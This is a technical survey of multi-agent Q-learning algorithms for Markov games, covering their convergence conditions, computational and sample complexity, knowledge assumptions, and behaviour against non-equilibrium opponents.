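Convergence proofs still mainly cover zero-sum and common-interest games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence to equilibrium in both classes for agents that learn independently from their own payoffs. Every result in the table except the last also requires suitable learning rates and endless exploration of all joint actions.

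| Algorithm | Further conditions | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Two-player zero-sum game | Minimax values, and a strategy that guarantees them |
| Friend-Q | None | The highest payoff the learner could get; equilibrium values if the game has a coordination equilibrium |
| Foe-Q | None | The payoff the learner can guarantee; equilibrium values if the game has an adversarial equilibrium |
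| Nash-Q | All stage games during learning have a global optimum, or all have a saddle point, and the agents always use it | Nash equilibrium values |
| Correlated Q-learning (certain variants) | Zero-sum or common-interest game | A stationary correlated equilibrium |
| Backups with the utilitarian rule | NoSDE game with known rewards and transitions | A cyclic correlated equilibrium |

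## How much data and computation do they need?

The convergence proofs don't bound the training time or the computation per update. Both can be very large, mainly because the algorithms store a value for every joint action.

### The size of the tables

The next table shows how many entries one learner stores in a game with 1,000 states and five actions per agent. Minimax-Q stores as many entries as foe-Q with two agents.

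| Algorithm | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Friend-Q or foe-Q | 25,000 | 3,125,000 |
| Nash-Q | 50,000 | 15,625,000 |

If each agent has five actions, two agents have 5² = 25 joint actions in each state, and five agents have 5⁵ = 3,125. Nash-Q keeps a table for each agent, so the total number of entries is also multiplied by the number of agents.

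An ordinary laptop can store 15.6 million numbers, so data is the more serious problem. Each step of play updates only one joint action in one state. Littman's soccer players averaged about 53 updates per joint action in each state. To reach the same average here, two agents need 1.3 million steps and five agents need 166 million. In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this growth the curse of multiagents. Their example is ten agents with ten actions each, which have ten billion joint actions in every state.

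### The cost of one backup

Friend-Q's maximum takes the least computation of the operators. It needs one pass through the stage game, which has 25 entries with two agents and 3,125 with five.

Foe-Q solves a linear program. If each agent has five actions, the program has six variables and five payoff constraints against one foe. Against four foes, it has 625 payoff constraints, one for each of the foes' joint actions. The linear program for correlated Q-learning has a variable for each joint action and 20 obedience constraints for each agent. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size.

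No known method for finding a Nash equilibrium has such a guarantee, even for two agents. One simple method is to guess which actions each agent uses with positive probability, then check the guess by solving linear equations and inequalities. There are 31 × 31 = 961 possible guesses when each agent has five actions, and about 1.1 trillion when each has 20. The Lemke–Howson algorithm needs no guesses and is usually quick, but in 2004 Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which the length of its path grows exponentially with the number of actions, whichever action it starts from.

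### What PPAD-completeness means

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding it. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the complexity class PPAD for search problems of this kind. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, define it through a problem called End of the Line:

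- A directed graph has up to 2ⁿ nodes, and each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The graph therefore consists of separate paths, loops and isolated nodes.
- Two small circuits compute the next and the previous node for any given node.
- One known node has an arrow out but none in, so a path starts there.
- The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends.

Such a node must exist, because the path from the known node must end somewhere. But if n is 100, the path may have about 10³⁰ nodes, and no known method always avoids a search that long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows the same kind of path from a known start to an equilibrium.

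Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game is PPAD-complete, as Hansen and Nie (2025) recount in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*. This means that the problem belongs to the class PPAD and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. With three or more players, finding a close approximation is PPAD-complete, but finding an exact equilibrium belongs to another class, FIXP, because the probabilities may be irrational.

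PPAD-completeness is strong evidence that no fast general algorithm exists, but not proof. It differs from NP-hardness, the usual evidence that a problem is hard. Deng and colleagues point out that finding these equilibria can be NP-hard only if NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

All these results concern the worst case as games grow. A Nash-Q learner with two agents and five actions each can easily solve its stage games.

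### Equilibria of the whole Markov game

Solving one stage game is only a step towards an equilibrium of the Markov game. A stationary equilibrium must hold in all states at once, and with 1,000 states and five actions in each, an agent has 5¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Finding such an equilibrium might therefore seem much harder than solving a matrix game.

Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of a discounted Markov game is also PPAD-complete, so in terms of complexity classes it is no harder than finding one in a matrix game. It is at least as hard, since a matrix game is a Markov game with one state and γ = 0. To prove that it is no harder, they defined a continuous function that takes all the agents' policies and shifts probability towards actions that would earn more. The policies that this function leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria,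 and finding an approximately unchanged set of policies can be translated into End of the Line.

Finding a stationary equilibrium remains PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, even in turn-taking games, whose stage games need no equilibrium solver. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proved this with a construction that uses many players. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved it for two players and γ = 1/2. Each state in the two-player construction has two actions, and the probability of the second action represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of states act as the gates of a circuit by constraining these numbers at equilibrium. An equilibrium therefore gives a solution to the circuit, and finding such a solution is a PPAD-complete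 problem.

The same construction shows that letting agents correlate their actions does not make the problem easier. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator again recommends actions, but each agent must decide whether to obey before it hears its recommendation. In a matrix game, a linear program finds such an equilibrium. In a turn-taking game, only one agent acts at a time, so there are no actions to correlate. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is then a stationary Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find.

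Even approximate solutions are hard to compute. Hansen and Nie proved that the two-player turn-taking problem is PPAD-complete, and that it remains PPAD-hard when each agent's payoff may be up to about 0.0006 below that of its best response, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

The task becomes easier if the agents may change their policies from round to round. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, a program that knows the rules can again work backwards from the last round:

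| Equilibrium | Fixed number of rounds | Stationary, no fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, simultaneous moves | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Nash, turn-taking | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| Coarse correlated, simultaneous moves | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard |

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford also found an easy class of turn-taking games without a fixed end. A polynomial-time algorithm finds a stationary equilibrium if each agent receives rewards in only one state, which it controls, and these rewards all have the same sign.

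These limits also apply to learning, because a program that knows the rules of a game can simulate it and run a learning algorithm on the simulation. A fast learning algorithm would therefore give a fast way to solve games whose rules are known. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, no version of Nash-Q can quickly find stationary equilibria in all general-sum games.

### How many games must the agents play?

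In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes planning, where the rules are known, from learning, where an agent has only samples, and warns that a method valid for planning may be unusable for learning. The difference matters in general-sum games. According to Jin, Liu and colleagues, an earlier algorithm learns a Nash equilibrium from a number of episodes polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, but it has no efficient way to compute the equilibrium from these data.

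In two-player zero-sum games, the computation is manageable, so researchers have concentrated on the amount of data. They usually consider games with S states, A actions for one player and B for the other, episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1. The goal is an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which the amounts the two players could gain by switching to best responses add up to at most ε.

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, proved that optimistic Nash Q-learning needs about H⁵SAB/ε² episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The algorithm keeps a Q-table of upper estimates, which start at H, and another of lower estimates, which start at 0. Each update adds a bonus to the upper estimate and subtracts it from the lower one. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so joint actions that have rarely been tried look attractive to both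 players. The algorithm therefore directs exploration itself instead of assuming there is enough of it, as the older convergence proofs did.

If one player uses the table of upper estimates and the other uses the table of lower estimates, their payoffs no longer add up to zero, so the stage game becomes general-sum. Bai and colleagues use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find, instead of searching for a Nash equilibrium.

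In papers on sample complexity, "Nash Q-learning" usually means an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022), for example, lists it as a special case of a framework for such games. The bound of H⁵SAB/ε² is for this zero-sum algorithm, so it gives no guarantee for Hu and Wellman's general-sum Nash-Q of 2003, despite the similar name.

### From the product of the action counts to their sum

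Any algorithm that estimates a value for each joint action needs data on all AB of them. Bai and colleagues reduced this to A + B with a second algorithm, V-learning, which stores values for states instead of joint actions. Each player runs its own copy:

1. In state s, draw an action from the current mixed strategy for that state and step.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′, and move V(s) towards r + V(s′) plus a bonus.
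3. Calculate the loss H − r − V(s′), and divide it by the probability of the action just played.
4. Add the result to that action's record, giving recent losses more weight, and shift probability towards actions with low recorded losses.

Suppose H is 10, the reward is 1, and the next state is worth 6. The loss is 3. If the player chose the action with probability 0.2, it records a loss of 15. It records nothing for this action in the other 80% of cases, so the average is 0.2 × 15 = 3, as it should be. (The algorithm also adds a small number to the probability, to keep rare actions from producing huge losses.)

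V-learning never uses the opponent's action or solves a stage game. It builds on the adversarial bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action while an adversary sets the reward for each action. A player's regret is how much less reward it received than the best single action would have given it in hindsight. For a player with A actions, good bandit algorithms keep the average regret after T rounds to about √(A/T), however many actions the adversary has. The average regret therefore falls to ε after about A/ε² rounds for that player and B/ε² for an opponent with B actions. In a zero-sum matrix game, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. V-learning applies this argument state by state, so the amount of data it needs grows with A + B rather than AB.

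The first bound for V-learning was H⁶S(A + B)/ε² episodes, which has one more factor of H than the bound for optimistic Nash Q-learning. With ten steps per episode, the V-learning bound was one fifth of the Nash Q-learning bound if each player had 100 actions, but four times as high if each had five. Jin, Liu and colleagues later removed the extra factor of H.

They also extended V-learning to general-sum games with any number of agents. It finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is now the largest number of actions any agent has. With ten agents and ten actions each, the bound contains a factor of 10 instead of ten billion. This is consistent with the PPAD results because the agents learn a weaker kind of equilibrium and their policies are not stationary.

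The policies that V-learning produces are awkward to use because the guarantee applies to a mixture of all its past strategies, and the last one it plays may be far from an equilibrium. To play the mixture, an agent picks a random past episode, uses the strategy from that time, and at the next step switches to the strategy from an even earlier episode. It must therefore store its whole training history. Daskalakis and colleagues found an algorithm for general-sum games whose policies depend only on the state and the step, but its bound grows with H¹⁰S³/ε³. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) improves the dependence on ε to 1/ε².

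V-learning runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state because low regret is much harder to achieve in the Markov game as a whole. Bai and colleagues showed that even with two states and two actions per player, learning a best response to a fixed opponent can be as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers assume is intractable. The opponent in their proof chooses its actions based on the history of play. Finding an equilibrium can therefore be easier than finding a best response to a particular opponent.

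### The best bounds for zero-sum games

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes ME-Nash-QL, an algorithm for zero-sum games that stores only about as many numbers as a Q-table with separate entries for each step. The next table compares it with earlier algorithms, including Nash-VI, which estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to plan.

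| Algorithm | Episodes needed | What the final policy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² | History |
| V-learning | H⁵S · max(A, B)/ε² | History |
| Nash-VI | H³SAB/ε² | State and step |
| ME-Nash-QL | H³SAB/ε² | State and step |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H³S(A + B)/ε² | |

V-learning has the best dependence on the number of actions, and Nash-VI and ME-Nash-QL have the best dependence on the length of the episode. None matches the lower bound in both respects. Li and colleagues name Q-FTRL as the leading method for optimal sample complexity, but it requires a simulator that can produce samples from any state.

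*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses posterior sampling instead. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible rules of the game, draws one set of rules from it, and plays a minimax policy for those rules. Over K episodes, the regret is of the order HS√(ABHK), apart from a logarithmic factor. This corresponds to about H³S²AB/ε² episodes, so the dependence on the number of states is worse than in the table. The analysis also covers the case where only one player uses this method and the other uses any learning algorithm.

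These formulas predict actual training times poorly. The bound for ME-Nash-QL applies only after about SABH¹⁰ steps, which is 2.5 × 10¹⁴ in the game with 1,000 states, five actions per player and episodes of ten steps. Nash-VI's threshold, S³ABH⁴, is by coincidence the same number here. The formula itself gives only 2.5 × 10⁸ steps for ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible total reward. In practice learning can be much faster. When Ishibashi and colleagues reran Littman's soccer experiment, minimax-Q came close to an equilibrium after a million steps.

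Li and colleagues mention Go as a game with enough states that their threshold is lower than Nash-VI's. They put the number of states at 2³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁰⁸, which is far too many to store in any table.

### Neural networks in place of tables

A minimax deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, which takes a description of the state and outputs a payoff for each joint action. These payoffs form a stage game. The learner solves it with the usual linear program and adjusts the network's weights to move its output toward the update target. The network can estimate values for states the learner has never visited.

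The convergence proof for minimax-Q does not carry over to networks, because it assumes that an update changes only one cell, while all states in a network share the same weights. Suppose a network with a single weight w estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. Neither state gives any reward, state 1 always leads to state 2, and the game then ends, so both true values are 0. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The update raises w, which also raises the estimate for state 2 and therefore the next target for state 1. Updates at state 2 lower w, but if training uses state 1 more than five times as often as state 2, w grows without limit. The agents have no choices in this game, so a better solution operator would not prevent this.

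Rawat notes that reinforcement learning algorithms have no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure. Guarantees are possible under further assumptions. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* derives a bound that grows as 1/ε² and does not depend on the number of states or actions. The lower bound for unrestricted games grows with both, so the paper's bound must depend on extra assumptions about the game or about what the network can represent.

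General-sum games add the problem of finding equilibria. In *DNQ*, Xie, Koh and colleagues (2026) trained a "deep Nash Q-network" on a bidding game with two to four agents. Each agent starts with a random budget. In each of five turns, all agents bid at once, and the highest bidder receives a reward of 1 and pays its bid. Each agent sees all previous bids but only its own remaining budget.

Training repeats four steps. The agents play a batch of games, a network called the critic learns to predict the payoffs of joint bids, a solver finds an equilibrium of the stage game with those predicted payoffs, and each agent's own policy network learns to imitate its part of that equilibrium. The critic sees all the budgets, but the policy networks do not.

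The exact version predicts a payoff for every agent and every joint bid. With four agents and bids from 0 to 15, that is 4 × 16⁴ = 262,144 numbers for each state. A pairwise version treats each pair of agents as playing a separate zero-sum game and averages each agent's strategies over its pairs. It needs only 6 × 16² = 1,536 numbers for each state. In the test with four agents, the pairwise version completed 200 rounds of training in about 40 minutes, while the exact version took about 20 hours for 87 rounds.

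Neither version guarantees an equilibrium, even if the critic's predictions are perfect. The version that needs less computation averages strategies, and the result need not be an equilibrium of the full game. With three or more agents, the exact version searches only for pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises. If it finds several, it averages them, and if it finds none, the agents learn nothing from that state. In the A–B game, where both agents want to match but prefer different actions, averaging the two pure equilibria would make each agent choose independently between A and B with equal probability, which is not an equilibrium.

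A more basic difference from Nash-Q is that DNQ's critic learns only immediate rewards. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and its only rival has 4. A bid of 5 wins now and leaves enough to win again, while a bid of 10 wins only once. The critic should learn a payoff of 1 for both bids, so the solver has no reason to save money. Xie and colleagues treat high spending as a sign of effective bidding, but a critic that ignores future rewards could also cause it. Their results show that the less computationally demanding version is much faster. They did not measure how much an agent could gain by changing its strategy, so the results do not show how close either version comes to an equilibrium.

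## What must each algorithm know, and is it common knowledge?

The bounds on data and computation assume that a learner has all the information its update needs. Discussions of these algorithms often conflate different kinds of requirement. A learner must observe some things during play, such as the other agents' actions, and know others beforehand, such as whether the game is zero-sum. Its Q-values also depend on an assumption about how the other agents play, and they match the payoffs it receives only if that assumption is true.

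| Algorithm | Sees at each step | Knows beforehand | Values match actual payoffs if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | State, own reward | Own actions | The others keep to fixed policies |
| Minimax-Q | State, own reward, opponent's action | Both agents' action sets; that the game is zero-sum | The opponent plays a minimax strategy |
| Friend-Q | State, own reward, others' actions | All action sets; that the others are friends | The others do what is best for the learner and break ties as it does |
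| Foe-Q | State, own reward, others' actions | All action sets; that the others are foes | The others do what is worst for the learner |
| Nash-Q | State, everyone's rewards, others' actions | All action sets | All agents play their parts of the same equilibrium |

If the condition in the last column fails, a minimax-Q or foe-Q learner with correct values still gets at least the payoff those values predict, but the other three learners can get less.

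None of the five algorithms needs to know the transition probabilities or any reward function in advance, not even its own. Albrecht and colleagues contrast this with game theory, which usually assumes that all agents know every component of the game. They add that in most real applications nobody can write down the full game, and the best substitute is often a simulator that produces samples.

### Seeing actions and seeing rewards

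A Q-learner does not need to know that other agents exist. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) distinguishes such learners from those that explicitly learn the values of joint actions. The other four algorithms in the table learn joint-action values, so they must see what every agent did.

Of the five algorithms, only Nash-Q needs the other agents' rewards as well as the learner's own. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, give a minimax-Q update that contains only the learner's own reward, and state that Nash-Q and correlated Q-learning assume the opponents' rewards are visible too. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, less carefully mentions Nash-Q and the minimax criterion together and then says that agents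 need access to the others' rewards, apparently in both cases. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) correctly attributes this requirement to Nash-Q alone.

Albrecht and colleagues describe the whole family with one general algorithm, which records all agents' rewards and keeps a table for each agent. They treat minimax-Q as a special case, but in a zero-sum game the second table is redundant because each agent's reward is the negative of the other's.

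Seeing everyone's rewards is easy if one designer trains all the agents in a simulator. If the agents belong to independent parties, a learner may have to rely on what the others report, and an agent can gain by lying. In the A–B game, the agents get (2, 1) if both play A, (1, 2) if both play B, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the column agent reports a reward of −1 for A–A instead of 1. In the row agent's learned tables, the column agent now prefers B whatever the row agent does, so the only equilibrium is B–B. The row agent therefore plays B and gets 1, while the column agent gets 2, its best outcome. The lie would not affect a friend-Q or foe-Q learner, because it ignores such reports.

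### Action sets and labels

Minimax-Q can lose its guarantee if its list of the opponent's actions is incomplete. Suppose the learner's table for rock, paper, scissors omits scissors from the opponent's actions. The linear program then gives a strategy of paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3, which appears to guarantee an average of at least 1/3 per round. An opponent that plays scissors beats this strategy by an average of 2/3 per round. The learner can add a column to its table when the opponent first plays a new action, but it has no protection against that action until then.

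Changing the opponent's label from friend to foe changes the Q-values in friend-or-foe Q-learning, but knowing that a game is zero-sum doesn't change them in minimax-Q. Zawadzki and colleagues note that foe-Q is the same algorithm as minimax-Q. It does the same arithmetic in a general-sum game, so whether the game is zero-sum matters only for interpreting the result.

### Playing the same equilibrium

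*Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) points out that different equilibria of a game can have different Q-functions. Nash-Q agents must therefore all select the same equilibrium.

This requirement concerns what the agents do, and they can meet it without knowing anything about each other if they see the same data and one designer has given them all the same program, starting values and selection rule. Knowledge becomes important when the agents have different owners, because someone who controls only one agent needs a reason to expect the others to play their parts of the equilibrium that their own agent has selected.

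### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge if every agent knows it. It is common knowledge if every agent also knows that every agent knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical definition in 1976. Both accounts imply this hierarchy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

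In the coordination game where two agents get 10 each for choosing the same action, suppose an organiser sends each agent a sealed letter saying that the plan is to play A. The plan is now mutual knowledge, but if each agent thinks it may be the only one with a letter, neither can be sure that the other will play A. If agent 1 then secretly finds out about agent 2's letter, agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows the plan, but agent 2 still doesn't know whether agent 1 does. If the organiser instead reads the plan aloud with both agents in the room, the plan becomes common knowledge, because each agent can see that the other has heard it and knows its partner has too.

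### What rational players need to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, proved that conditions much weaker than common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality, or of the equilibrium itself are enough for a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had often written as if such common knowledge were required. In the paper, to know something is to assign it probability 1, and a player is rational if its action maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. A player's conjecture is its probability distribution over what the others will do.

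If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is a best response to the rest. The players don't need to know that the others know this too. In an example from "Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium", Rowena and Colin get 2 each if both play C, 1 each if both play D, and nothing otherwise. Both play D, and each is certain that the other will, so they are in equilibrium. Yet Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin considers her equally likely to play C or D, so their actions are mutual knowledge but not common knowledge.

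The main results concern players who are uncertain what the others will do. A player's mixed strategy then describes what the other players believe about that player's action, and nobody has to randomise deliberately.

**Two players.** If both players' payoffs, their rationality and their conjectures are mutual knowledge, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose Colin thinks Rowena might play a certain action. He knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are, and what her conjecture about his play is. He would rule out any action that was not a best response to that conjecture, so this action must be one. The same reasoning applies to every action Rowena thinks Colin might play. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

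The general-sum game from the explanation of Nash-Q shows how this reasoning eliminates other beliefs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Down** | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the row agent expects Left with probability 0.6. Its expected payoff is then 1.8 from Up and 1.4 from Down. If the column agent knows this, it is certain that the row agent will play Up, and its best response is Right. But a row agent that knew the column agent's conjecture would expect Right with certainty, which contradicts its expectation of Left with probability 0.6. In this game, the only conjectures that can be mutual knowledge between rational agents are the equilibrium ones, Up with probability 2/3 and Left with probability 1/2.

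With three or more players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if the players have a common prior, their payoffs and rationality are mutual knowledge, and their conjectures are common knowledge.

Players with a common prior hold different beliefs only because they have different information. With three players, two could disagree about the third, but Aumann and Brandenburger show that the stronger conditions are necessary even when they agree. In their example, Rowena and Colin each show one side of a coin. Rowena wins if the sides match, and Colin wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a sure payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which gives him 3 if the sides match and 0 if they differ.

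In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails with equal probability, so a bet that their choices match is worth 1.5 to Matt, and he takes the sure payoff instead. But if Matt has information that makes him think a match has probability 3/4, the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. He still thinks each of them is equally likely to choose heads or tails, so nobody disagrees about any single player. The players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and their conjectures are mutual knowledge, but the result is not an equilibrium. In another version, the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior, and Matt again takes the bet.

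These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players who know very little can still reach an equilibrium by accident. Agents whose designer gave them all the same program can do so too, but because the designer arranged it rather than by accident.

Knowing someone's conjecture is still a demanding condition. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car. She knows the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what those statistics are, so she knows his conjecture about her. If he doesn't know that she knows it, his conjecture is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. They say they do not want to make too much of this story.

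Aumann wrote in 1987 that the common knowledge assumption underlies all of game theory, and that an analysis is incoherent unless the model itself is common knowledge. The 1995 paper withdraws this claim and concludes that nothing about the real world has to be common knowledge among the players.

### Learning when the others' payoffs are unknown

In *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, Hu (1998) sketched a way for agents to reach an equilibrium without knowing each other's payoff functions in advance. The agents form beliefs about one another during play. They are in what Hu called a conjectural equilibrium if each agent's beliefs are consistent with the actual outcome and its strategy is a best response to those beliefs. Beliefs and strategies then stop changing.

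Every Nash equilibrium is a conjectural equilibrium, but a conjectural equilibrium can leave an agent worse off. Suppose agent 1 can either take a payoff of 1 or let agent 2 choose between (3, 2) and (0, 0), with agent 1's payoff listed first. Agent 2 would choose (3, 2), but agent 1 believes it would choose (0, 0). Agent 1 therefore takes the 1 and never sees anything that contradicts its belief. This is a conjectural equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 would gain 2 by letting agent 2 choose. If agent 1 kept exploring, it would eventually discover that its belief was wrong.

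The learning algorithm in Hu's sketch is an early form of Nash-Q, so the learner still sees the other agent's reward in every round. Each reward is a sample of the other agent's payoff function, which the learner doesn't know in advance, so the information is incomplete only at the start.

### Do all three algorithms assume common knowledge?

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, object that minimax-Q, Nash-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning all inherit game theory's common-knowledge assumptions. They consider these assumptions unrealistic in security, where adversaries conceal information. They left all three algorithms out of their experiments because, they write, the algorithms require "common knowledge of payoffs, zero-sum, or known friend/foe status".

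For a critical analysis of the assumptions, they cite *Game Theory: A Critical Introduction* (1995) by the economists Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis. Hargreaves Heap and Varoufakis distinguish common knowledge of rationality from the further assumption that the players' beliefs about each other are consistently aligned. They argue that Nash equilibrium depends on this alignment and that rationality alone does not produce it.

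The A–B game supports their argument. If each agent expects the equilibrium it prefers, both get nothing, although each chooses the best action given its beliefs. This can happen even if their payoffs and rationality are common knowledge. In Aumann and Brandenburger's terms, the agents do not know each other's conjectures.

The criticism fits Nash-Q best. A Nash-Q learner must see the other agents' rewards and relies on those agents to select the same equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Varoufakis question whether beliefs will align in this way. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022), which uses Nash Q-values, explicitly assumes that rationality is common knowledge and that each agent sees all the others' immediate rewards.

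Common knowledge of payoffs is more than Nash-Q requires. Nash-Q learns the payoffs from experience, and with two agents, mutual knowledge of payoffs, rationality and conjectures is enough to justify the equilibrium. With three or more agents, Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem does require common knowledge, but of the conjectures rather than the payoffs. The alternative that Gallego and colleagues propose also assumes that each agent sees the other's actions and rewards afterwards, so the visibility of rewards doesn't distinguish Nash-Q from it.

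In friend-or-foe Q-learning, the learner needs each of the other agents to be labelled a friend or a foe beforehand, and it cannot check these labels. The labels are private information, however. A foe-Q learner's guarantee does not depend on whether the other agents know how it has labelled them, or even on whether they are really foes.

Friend-Q needs more from the other agents, because a friend can do what is best for the learner only if it can find out what that is. This is simple if the two always receive the same reward, since the friend then learns the learner's payoffs along with its own. A friend with different rewards might not know which joint action the learner prefers. If several joint actions are equally good, the agents also need a shared way of breaking ties.

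The charge of assuming common knowledge applies least to Minimax-Q, because its guarantee does not depend on why the opponent chooses an action. The guarantee holds even if the opponent is irrational, has mistaken beliefs about the learner, or does not know the game's payoffs. The learner needs a complete list of the opponent's actions and accurate Q-values, and it must be able to keep its random draws secret. None of these requires the two agents to share knowledge.

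Zero-sum payoffs are necessary for the further claim that the guaranteed payoff is the value of the game, meaning what the learner should expect against a rational opponent. Return to the stage game that illustrated minimax-Q, with the learner's payoffs only:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4 | 0 |
| **Down** | 1 | 3 |

The learner can guarantee 2 by playing Up with probability 1/3. Now suppose the opponent gets 1 for Left and 0 for Right, whatever the learner does. A rational opponent always plays Left, so a learner that knew these payoffs would play Up and get 4. Minimax-Q still learns a value of 2 and gets 2. Its guarantee is sound, but a learner that knows the opponent's payoffs can expect more than 2.

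Agents can learn in a zero-sum game without knowing that it is zero-sum. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes learning rules that converge in zero-sum Markov games even though neither player knows the other's objective. In the setting with the least information, the players don't see each other's actions and may not know that they have an opponent.

Gallego and colleagues therefore had less reason to exclude minimax-Q from their experiments than to exclude Nash-Q. One of their test games is a repeated version of Matching Pennies, the coin game that Rowena and Colin play, with payoffs of 1 and −1. The game is zero-sum, each player has two known actions, and each sees what the other did. A minimax-Q learner would have had all the information it needed, and its converged strategy would have averaged 0 per round against any opponent.

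## How do they fare against opponents that do not play the equilibrium?

In Matching Pennies, a learner can expect at most an average of 0 per round against a perfect opponent. Against an opponent that always shows heads, a learner could win every round by reacting to this habit, but a converged minimax-Q learner does not react and still averages 0.

### Rationality and convergence

In 2001, Bowling and Veloso proposed two criteria for learning algorithms:

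- Rationality: if the other agents settle on fixed strategies, the learner settles on a best response to them.
- Convergence: the learner always settles on a fixed strategy. Researchers usually test this in self-play.

If all agents use an algorithm that meets both criteria, they end up in a Nash equilibrium, because each settles on a best response to the others' strategies.

Minimax-Q converges in zero-sum games, but it is not rational in this sense. Suppose a converged minimax-Q learner plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always plays rock. The learner plays each action a third of the time and averages 0 per round, while the best response, paper, would earn 1. More rounds do not help, because the learner's strategy depends only on its Q-values, and the value of paper against rock is 1 however often the opponent plays rock. Nash-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning have the same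 weakness. All three must observe every action of the opponent, but their solution operators do not use the frequency of each action.

A minimax-Q learner that has only faced an opponent who always plays rock may still play paper by luck. With Littman's starting values of 1 and γ = 0, the columns for the opponent's untried actions, paper and scissors, stay at 1, so the linear program returns paper.

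Ordinary Q-learning, by contrast, learns to play paper against this opponent, but two Q-learners can cycle through rock, paper and scissors without settling.

### Win or learn fast

Bowling and Veloso's own algorithm, WoLF policy hill-climbing, aims to meet both criteria. WoLF stands for "win or learn fast". Like ordinary Q-learning, it stores one value for each of the learner's own actions and ignores what the opponent plays. Unlike Q-learning, it also keeps a mixed strategy, which it changes gradually:

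1. In state s, draw an action from the current strategy, with some random exploration.
2. Update the action's Q-value with the ordinary Q-learning rule.
3. Update the average of all the strategies used in s so far.
4. Use the Q-values to compare the expected payoffs of the current strategy and the average strategy. If the current one is better, the learner is winning and takes a small step. Otherwise it takes a large step.
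5. Raise the probability of the action with the highest Q-value by the size of the step, and lower the other probabilities by the same total.

Suppose the learner's Q-values are −0.2 for rock, 0.3 for paper and −0.1 for scissors. It currently plays them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and its average strategy plays each with probability one third. The current strategy's expected payoff is −0.07, which is below the average strategy's 0, so the learner is losing. It therefore takes a large step of 0.04, which raises paper to 0.24 and lowers rock to 0.48 and scissors to 0.28. If it were winning, it would take a small step of 0.01, which would raise paper only to 0.21.

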